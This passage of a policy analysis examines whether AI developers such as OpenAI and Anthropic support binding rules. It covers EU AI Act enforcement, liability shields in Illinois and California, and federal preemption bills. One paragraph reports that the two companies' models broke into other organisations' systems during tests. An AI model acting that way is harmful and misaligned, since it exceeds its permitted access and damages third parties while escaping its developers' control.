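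OpenAI gave almost the same reasons for supporting this code as for signing the earlier one. It had attached information about origin to its images since 2024 and had since added watermarks, so the code again matched its existing work. It asked the Commission to consider the limits of current techniques, since people can remove this information and watermarks can degrade. OpenAI's existing practices explain both decisions better than the subjects of the codes do. If the subject of a rule decided its position, the company should have been less willing to support a code on deepfakes than one on catastrophic risk. As with the earlier code, though, the legal duties applied whether or not a company signed.

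The EU also amended the Act itself in 2026, through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These rules cover many present harms, such as discrimination in hiring. But the package also added a ban on some present harms. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

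The developers' positions on the Omnibus are unclear. Their statements on the Code of Practice came earlier and concern the duties for general-purpose models. Kaplan said in July 2025 that Meta shared the concerns of European businesses that had sought more time, and OpenAI called for simpler rules for start-ups and small companies. Both positions are compatible with supporting a delay, but neither was a response to the package the EU later adopted. The delay may also have mattered less to model developers than to businesses that sell or use AI for hiring and other high-risk purposes.

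### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers make the Act much stronger than SB 53, which lets developers decide whether their own frameworks are adequate.

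Mätzler, a representative of AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission thus began enforcing the safety and copyright duties together, so developers could not expect it to neglect either.

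OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named both companies in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) and said that several Chinese firms had received requests too. She thought AI companies' warnings about the dangers of their products might be partly marketing. She added that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous.

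The two companies reportedly cooperated with the Commission, at least at first. Both told it about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This cooperation is weak evidence that they support the law, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

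The incidents also exposed a dispute about whether the Act covers research and testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's authority. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also see a gap in the rules for research, testing and development. A Commission spokesman rejected that reading in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He said the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

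How strongly the Act binds developers will also depend on the AI Office's resources and access to models. The office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few, and US export controls delayed its testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months. A company can sign the code and still not want the law to apply inside its laboratories, where the summer's break-ins began. If OpenAI or Anthropic used the research exemption to refuse the AI Office's requests, that would be stronger evidence that they resist binding rules than their signatures are that they support them.

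## Is liability a separate dividing line?

Developers may care more about whether a rule could make them pay victims than about whether it is binding or which harm it covers. If so, we would expect them to accept disclosure duties, such as those in SB 53, and resist liability for both catastrophic and present harms. We would also expect them to welcome liability shields, which are laws that protect companies from claims they would otherwise have to pay. Illinois's SB 3444 and the first version of California's SB 813 offered developers such protection.

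### How each kind of rule changes a company's costs

Developers can owe money for harm even where no AI law applies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that people and companies in California are generally responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. This lets injured people recover their losses and gives companies a reason to be careful. Immunity from liability removes both benefits. A disclosure duty leaves the general law in place and adds the cost of preparing documents, with fines for companies that fail to publish them.

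An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an accident that costs other people $500 million. An extra safeguard would cost $4 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. Publishing a safety plan would cost $1 million a year. For simplicity, assume a liable developer always pays for the whole accident.

| Rule (invented figures) | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with the safeguard |
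|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $10 million | $9 million |
| Liability and a disclosure duty | $11 million | $10 million |
| Shield in return for disclosure | $1 million | $5 million |

Under liability alone, the developer expects to pay 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year, without the safeguard. With the safeguard it expects to pay $9 million, made up of $5 million for accidents and $4 million for the safeguard, so buying it is cheaper. The disclosure duty adds $1 million in both cases, so it doesn't change that choice. Under the shield, the developer no longer pays for accidents, so it saves $4 million by going without the safeguard, and victims bear the expected loss of $10 million.

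The example also shows why a company might gladly accept a disclosure duty in exchange for a liability shield. Its lowest expected cost falls from $9 million to $1 million. Real liability is weaker than in the example, since victims have to prove their case and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Disclosure can also have more effect than in the example, since a published plan may embarrass a careless company or give victims evidence against it.

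### Illinois's proposed shield

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

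The shield therefore covered only catastrophic risk, and it protected developers who were careless but not reckless. Oddly, if a developer's carelessness helped someone seriously injure 100 people with a chemical weapon, the developer could have claimed the shield, but if only 99 were injured, the victims could still have sued under the general law.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and nobody would have judged whether these were adequate. A developer that followed a weak protocol could have had the same protection as one that followed a strong protocol. The bill also let a developer skip publishing both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had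 already evaluated in a similar way.

Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, OpenAI had proposed almost the same two routes to California as ways to comply with state requirements. In Illinois, they would also have given developers protection from lawsuits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the European code, so they would probably have qualified with little extra work.

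Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

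Two legal scholars whom Munis interviewed also criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically applies strict liability to highly dangerous activities, which means a company can be held responsible regardless of its state of mind. SB 3444 would instead have required a victim to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the bill gave developers almost complete protection in return for a very weak requirement.

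OpenAI changed its position within a month. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes May testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and helped align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had been silent on the safe harbor, she said, and some people had mistaken this for support.

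The bill's text makes this explanation hard to accept. Under SB 3444, publishing the protocol and the report was a condition for receiving the shield, not a free-standing duty, and the European and federal routes were other ways of meeting the conditions. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing of developers. According to Transformer, its sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI may have cared most about consistent rules, but it supported a bill whose main legal effect was to limit liability.

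Anthropic's opposition is evidence against the liability hypothesis, since the bill would probably have protected Anthropic too. But the company gave up little by opposing it. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and criticising the bill couldistinguish Anthropic from a rival. The bill never reached a vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

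### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California's SB 813 originally proposed a broader liability shield. Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

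This protection covered both kinds of harm. The certifying bodies had to plan for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the defence applied to any personal injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a certified chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves. A victim's family could not have won a lawsuit, even though SB 243, then before the legislature, proposed a right to sue over such products.

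The defence also protected companies that used a certified product. In another of the committee's examples, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but deploys them anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could have claimed nothing from either the company or the developer. The committee thought the rule would discourage companies from looking for dangers, because their findings might later help to prove intent. It also expected certifying bodies to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

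Supporters of the bill, who included academics, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Legal protection would have given companies a strong reason to submit to those standards. The committee replied that certification could be attractive without immunity, because customers and public agencies would trust certified products more.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care and to limit the protection to developers. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had been careful, but a victim could overcome that assumption with evidence. By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer listed any protection from lawsuits in its summary of the bill's provisions, although its estimate of court costs still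 mentioned the presumption.

Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for recognising qualified AI auditors. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

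An audit can therefore help a developer persuade a court that it took care, but the court still decides. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had said courts could already do something close to this. OpenAI endorsed the final version, which gives developers no immunity.

The trade groups' reaction to the first version is harder to reconcile with the liability hypothesis. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress all opposed a bill that offered their members protection from nearly all claims over injuries and damage. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifying bodies, that industry was excluded from those bodies, and that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. TechNet preferred established international standards organisations. At least in April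 2025, these groups did not value immunity enough to accept the certification system that came with it.

TechNet still opposed the bill in January 2026, when it complained that the proposed system "lacks clear incentives". It may have meant that companies had little reason to seek certification that no longer protected them in court. The official lists of supporters and opponents from April 2025 and January 2026 include the trade groups but no AI developers, so they don't show where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stood.

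### Paying for present harms

A law that did little besides impose liability would best test whether developers object to paying for present harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes close. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but the act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law, for example over a defective design or a missing warning.

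Product liability can be easier to prove than ordinary carelessness, because a claim can focus on what was wrong with the product. The act isn't limited to present harms, but they would probably produce most of the early cases, since people are already being injured. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would also make a company that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if it materially and substantially changes the product. The large developers' positions on both bills are unclear, so neither bill yet confirms or refutes the hypothesis.

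SB 1119 provides better evidence. It lets families sue over actual harm to children, and OpenAI endorsed it and asked the governor to sign it while facing a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine. OpenAI would not have done so if it refused all liability for present harms. But legislators narrowed the right to sue on the day OpenAI sent its endorsement, so the company may have accepted liability only within limits.

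Anthropic, too, backed a bill that Munis reported would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. It supported the bill, Illinois's SB 3261, in April 2026 as an alternative to SB 3444. Munis's summary may overstate the bill. Its full name was the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) begins with published safety plans and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic also had less to lose than OpenAI from such a rule, because it does not allow users under 18.

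### Did Anthropic keep its 2024 position?

In 2024, Anthropic wanted developers with poor safety protocols to share liability after a catastrophe, instead of having the state judge those protocols in advance. A company that mainly wanted to avoid paying for harm would have proposed advance review instead of liability.

Anthropic did not make that liability rule a condition of its later support. It endorsed SB 53, which had no such clause, and did not ask for one when it suggested improvements. In Illinois it supported SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. The findings in SB 3261, as the Illinois General Assembly published them, included a statement that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". "Due care" is a term from negligence law, but a general finding is much weaker than a rule that makes a developer pay when its safety plan is poor.

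The version of SB 315 that passed focused on catastrophic risk and gave private citizens no right to sue. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. The penalties punish companies for breaking the law and do not compensate victims. The maximum penalty per violation is also small compared with the harms, at 0.3% of the $1 billion in property damage that the law treats as catastrophic.

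OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. It is unclear who asked for the amendment that ruled out private lawsuits. The amendment differs from the shield in SB 3444 because declining to create a new right to sue does not by itself remove claims that victims already have under general law. Anthropic could therefore oppose the shield and support SB 315 without contradicting itself, although it was no longer pressing for the wider liability it had proposed in 2024.

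SB 315 also required yearly audits by outside firms, which makes it a stronger disclosure law than SB 53. Anthropic sent representatives when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, a trade group, objected to the audits because they had no established national standards. It resisted a duty to prove compliance even though the law gave victims no new grounds to sue.

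### Whether positions follow liability

| Bill | Harm | Effect on victims' claims | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Catastrophic | Quality of the safety plan counts towards liability | Opposed | Conditional support |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic | No new claims | Sought another way to comply | Endorsed |
| SB 3444 | Catastrophic | Blocked unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Supported the bill, then rejected the shield | Opposed |
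| SB 315 | Catastrophic | No new claims | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| SB 813, first version | Both | Almost all blocked if the product was certified | No recorded position | No recorded position |
| SB 813, final text | Both | An audit counts as evidence | Endorsed | No recorded position |
| SB 1119 | Present | Families can sue over actual harm | Endorsed | Negotiated a limited exemption |

OpenAI's positions don't consistently depend on whether a bill creates liability. In 2025 it tried to get around SB 53, a disclosure law that gave victims no new claims, and a year later it endorsed SB 1119, which let families sue. If liability were the dividing line, OpenAI would have accepted SB 53 and opposed SB 1119. SB 3444, which included a liability shield, fits that pattern better, but OpenAI rejected the shield once it had become controversial.

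The hypothesis fits more of the record if it is limited to catastrophic risk. The catastrophic-risk laws that OpenAI and Anthropic both came to support leave existing liability alone and add duties that only the state can enforce. Since Anthropic's proposal in 2024, neither company has made its support conditional on new rights for victims of a catastrophe. But we would see the same pattern if legislators had simply left liability out to get their bills passed. A bill that combined SB 53's disclosure duties with Anthropic's 2024 liability rule would distinguish the two explanations, because developers would have to accept or oppose the liability rule openly.

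## Are developers objecting to binding rules, or to states making them?

In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. If developers who argue this way mean it, some of their opposition to state bills is to states making the rules rather than to binding rules themselves. But Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by early December 2026, so a company that rejects state law in favour of federal law may end up bound by neither.

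### Preemption and the patchwork argument

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Both are forms of preemption. A federal ceiling stops states from adding stricter rules, while a federal floor overrides only weaker ones. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident and one state gave them three. A ceiling would override the three-day deadline, but with a floor, developers would still have to meet it in that state. Congress could also temporarily suspend state laws without replacing them with any federal duty.

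Supporters of preemption usually say they want to avoid a "patchwork" of different state rules. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

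The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, close to the number OpenAI had cited that August. Only 131 became law, so the number of bills greatly overstates the number of rules.

Different rules also don't always conflict. If one state requires a report in 15 days and another in three, a company can satisfy both by reporting in three. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave a better example of conflicting rules at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most.

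The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk because the laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble one another. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 also used SB 53's computing threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports.

### What each preference predicts

A company that sincerely prefers federal law should support strong federal bills, while one that prefers no law should support federal preemption of state laws but resist the duties that come with it.

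| Federal proposal | If a company prefers federal law to state law | If a company prefers no law |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption with no federal duties | Asks for duties first | Supports |
| Preemption with weak duties | May accept | Supports |
| Preemption with strong duties | Supports | Opposes |
| Strong duties, with stricter state laws left standing | Supports, perhaps reluctantly | Opposes |

The third row is harder to interpret because a company may accept strong federal duties as the lesser burden if it thinks states will otherwise pass stricter laws. The first and last rows are therefore the most informative, because preemption and federal duties appear separately there.

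### What OpenAI and Google asked the White House for

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google responded to a White House request for input on a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites both submissions as examples of companies using competition with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Fear of China could be used to argue for a single national rule as well as for no rule, so the companies' requests matter more than this language.

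OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Companies would share what they knew and give the government access where appropriate, in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI did not ask for a binding federal law to replace state laws. In a letter to Governor Newsom five months later, it similarly proposed letting a voluntary federal agreement count as compliance with state requirements.

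Google asked for a unified national framework and for federal legislation to override state rules on frontier models. It was less specific about what that framework should require of developers, so its submission could reflect an objection to binding rules in general or only to states making them.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The moratorium covered laws on present harms as well as catastrophic risk. It is the clearest case of preempting state laws without creating federal duties to replace them.

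That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI's position was less definite. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May that he wanted one light-touch federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules, but this didn't amount to endorsing a freeze without one.

Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay in June. He called it too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and warned that it would leave the country with no state action and no national policy. He asked for a federal transparency standard, which could then override state laws. He was willing to accept preemption only if it came with federal duties, as we would expect if he preferred federal law.

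The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. If the reports of lobbying are accurate, the four companies' support for the moratorium fits a preference for no law. A ten-year freeze would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to legislate, though the companies may have expected it to do so during that time.

### Overriding state laws without Congress

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws by other means. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according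 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration also opposed a state disclosure bill when it had no binding federal equivalent to offer. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier safety bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, written by a Republican, died in the Republican-majority state Senate. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

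xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state's law against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. The lawsuit shows that xAI objected to a binding state rule on a present harm. Congress was not offering a federal rule on discrimination, so it's unclear from the lawsuit whether xAI would accept one.

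### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them.

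Trahan's office said the draft would override California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. It also said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

In exchange, the draft would have imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish safety frameworks, report on models before release and report incidents to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Outside organisations licensed by CAISI would have audited the developers, which made the draft stronger than SB 53. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

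The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the industry group NetChoice objected to the duties, calling the auditing regime "aggressive" and raising fears about companies' trade secrets. The objection is consistent with wanting no law, but the group's position doesn't show what any single developer wants.

Safety groups and unions attacked the preemption clause instead. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. The lawmakers had reason to worry about the clause's scope, because development and use are hard to separate. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example,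 a company could argue that it can comply only by training the model differently.

OpenAI gave the draft conditional support. Lehane called it "a productive step forward" in July and considered many of its provisions "worthy of support", but didn't say which. He also listed duties he wanted in federal law, including independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections. In March 2025 OpenAI had offered the federal government a voluntary partnership, but by July 2026 it was asking for legal requirements. The positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI on the draft are unclear.

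### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They said it would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

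| Version | State laws it would override | Outside checks on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits by federally licensed organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
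| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bind developers far more tightly than California's SB 53, which lets a company decide what its safety framework should contain within a list of topics. Under the House bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if they made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In 2024, Anthropic had resisted this kind of judgment before any harm occurred, although under the bill private assessors would make it with federal supervision.

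The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each violation of an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and executives who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

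Besides uniform rules, developers would in return gain the right to demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and to challenge a final order in court. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this procedure as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration had recently imposed and then lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models, so developers had reason to value a fixed procedure. Companies might therefore support the bill partly to limit the government's power over them.

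The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's but has no end date. It covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, and protect minors.

The bill would therefore override state laws on frontier safety, where they already agree most, but not those on age verification, where Schruers found his best example of a conflict. A company that mainly wanted to escape contradictory rules would gain less from the clause than one that wanted to stop states from adding to their frontier safety laws.

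ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill a mixed review. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. The CCIA, which campaigns for one national rulebook, was not among them, but its absence is weak evidence of opposition. Individual developers' positions on the bill are also unclear, because Lehane's favourable comments were about the draft and came eight days before the bill was introduced.

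On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that made the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The outline would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors largely without people.

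A federal standard that let states pass stricter rules would be a better test of developers' sincerity, because companies couldn't be supporting it to escape those rules. A company could still oppose it in good faith because it left the patchwork of state laws in place. To be convincing, that company would need to support an equally strong federal bill that barred states from going further.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

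Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane said California established the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent checks. He argued that because these states are large, building their approach into federal law would make a national standard easier to establish.

Under the plan, OpenAI can support state laws while still arguing for a federal one. Lehane wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. OpenAI had divided state and federal roles the same way in its letter on SB 1047. Lehane still wanted states to experiment with youth protection, energy and environmental policy, and AI education.

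Reverse federalism can also work against stronger laws. If states are meant to match existing laws, any state that adds a requirement creates the "policy creep" that Lehane warned against. But OpenAI supported Illinois's law even though it requires yearly audits, so the company has accepted at least one large addition. Its response to another, such as a state power to stop a release, would show how much stricter the common standard could become under the plan.

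Lehane also wanted federal testing to shift safety policy towards preventing harm, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. This is hard to explain if OpenAI's real aim was to avoid federal control. However, he left open what the government could do if a model failed a test, and a test without consequences would add little beyond disclosure.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a separate bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the proposals in mid-September, citing unnamed sources. The proposals would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The government might need to involve a federal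 court to block a model's release. The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws on certain risks from AI models.

Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and feared that the talks could let the industry police itself.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" steps, so the bill could still amount to self-policing despite its government auditors. The critics were right if companies could largely define reasonable precautions for themselves, but the bill would be much stronger than SB 53 if auditors could test any model and a court could stop its release.

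Anthropic's scepticism is more informative than OpenAI's support. A company that wanted only relief from state laws would welcome a weak federal bill that overrode them. Anthropic did not, even though its own draft federal bill includes a preemption clause. OpenAI's support is consistent with wanting either a strong or a weak bill, because the talks it backed could have produced either. Altman had met Cruz on 29 July, but the meeting alone doesn't show which OpenAI wanted.

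The senators never agreed on a text that would have forced companies to choose. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that they disagreed over how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

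### The midterm elections and the veto

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give the margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January 2027, a strong federal bill will therefore be more likely to reach a vote, and a bill that mainly overrides state laws will be less likely to.

Trump could veto either. He demanded a single federal standard in 2025, but in September 2026 he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If all Democrats voted to override, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, which would take all the Democrats and four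 Republicans.

The threat of a veto makes developers' positions harder to judge. A company can endorse a strong bill at little risk if it expects the president to block it, and an opponent can stay silent and let him veto it. General praise for a federal bill in 2027 will therefore be weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because Newsom was likely enough to sign SB 53 that the company had to expect to comply. Detailed requests to strengthen or weaken a particular duty would be better evidence, as would support for a strong bill that Republicans had agreed to and Trump had promised to sign.

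If Congress remains deadlocked, developers will again have to decide whether to support state laws. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, plans to reintroduce it, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships. A company that sincerely prefers federal law could still support state laws until Congress acts, as Anthropic did with SB 53 and OpenAI now does under reverse federalism. If a company kept opposing state laws while no federal law could pass, it would seem more likely that it wanted no law at all.

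Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he proposes federal safety requirements, independently verified standards and fines for violating them. In 2024 OpenAI told him that rules on these risks belonged at the federal level. If he introduces a federal bill with duties like those in SB 1047, OpenAI will have to judge the duties on their merits rather than object to a state imposing them.

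## What changed when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory rules in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for binding rules on catastrophic risk, including independent checks that neither had asked California to put in SB 53. OpenAI changed its position more, because in March 2025 it had offered the federal government only a voluntary partnership. Anthropic had accepted some binding rules since 2024 but had resisted letting a government judge its safeguards before any harm occurred, until it proposed ways to do that in June 2026. But by October neither company was proposing to let officials halt a model on their own authority.

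### OpenAI from June to September

In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI called for a national framework based on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a stronger CAISI (the federal centre that tests AI models), and a wider government effort to prepare for AI-related threats. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI. Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

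*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the duties OpenAI proposed. Developers would evaluate and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks and undergo independent assessment and auditing. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models. But according to a line Mowshowitz quotes from the blueprint, CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments".

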